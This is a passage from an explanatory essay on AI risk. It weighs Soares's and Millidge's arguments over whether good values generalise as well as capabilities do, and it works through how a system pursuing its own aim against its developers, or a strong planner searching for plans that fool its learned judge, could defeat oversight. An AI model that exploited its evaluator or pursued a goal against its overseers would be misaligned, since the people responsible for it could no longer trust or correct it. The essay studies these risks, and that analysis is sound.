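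The two studies are therefore compatible. A model can rank outcomes consistently in single questions and still lose track of its aim over hundreds of steps. If the chance of this is 1% at each step, the model has a 37% chance of still pursuing its aim after 100 steps. Cutting the chance per step to 0.1% raises that to 90%. More reliable models would stay coherent over longer tasks, and their erratic failures would occur in tasks that are longer still.

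The evidence from long tasks is more relevant to present risk, because a system can't carry out a plan against its developers if it keeps forgetting the plan. That evidence is less reassuring about later systems. Neither study tested whether a model keeps one goal of its own across many unrelated tasks, which the strongest version of the risk argument depends on.

### Understanding values and acting on them

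Soares expects capability to carry over to new situations better than good behaviour does. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues the opposite in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024). One of his reasons is that judging a result is usually easier than achieving it. Most people can tell that a cure for cancer would be good without being able to produce one. A system could therefore understand what people value in situations far beyond its ability to act.

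Another of Millidge's reasons is that language models learn a great deal about human values just by learning to predict text, because people write constantly about what they approve and disapprove of. There is much less data on how to carry out a long plan in a world full of surprises, which may be why models could discuss ethics before they could work reliably as agents. Developers can use this understanding of values in training by having one model judge another's behaviour, and the judge's sense of what people want may apply to cases that no person has labelled.

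Soares had anticipated part of this two years earlier. He imagined a team that successfully trains a system to answer moral questions and to let its operators remove it from games, and concludes that alignment is easy. He expects such results to create a false sense of security, because a system can understand a standard without adopting it. People now know that natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but they still use contraception and do not want to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation about reproduction. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but Soares sees no reason to think a more intelligent chimpanzee would be more willing to give up its hunger for the sake of its genes.

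The comparison with contraception is weaker than it looks, because evolution could not use people's understanding of fitness to shape their desires. Nobody had that understanding until very recently. Developers can reward a model for acting on its understanding of human values from the beginning. Soares accepts that people have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee these problems and adjust the training.

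A stronger reply to Millidge is that a powerful search will find the mistakes in whatever judges its plans. Suppose a learned judge of human values rates one plan in 10,000 as excellent when it is harmful. A system that considers ten plans per task will come across such a plan about once in 1,000 tasks. With the same judge, a system that considers a million plans per task will find about 100 of them each time, and will choose one if it scores higher than the good plans. The opponents that beat KataGo exploited its evaluation of Go positions in much the same way.

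So Millidge's argument works best when a system's plans stay close to ordinary human ones, as they do in most uses of today's models. For a superintelligence, the judge would have to improve at least as fast as the search. Checking a plan is often easier than finding one, which helps, but some harmful plans may look good to any judge that can't predict their consequences.
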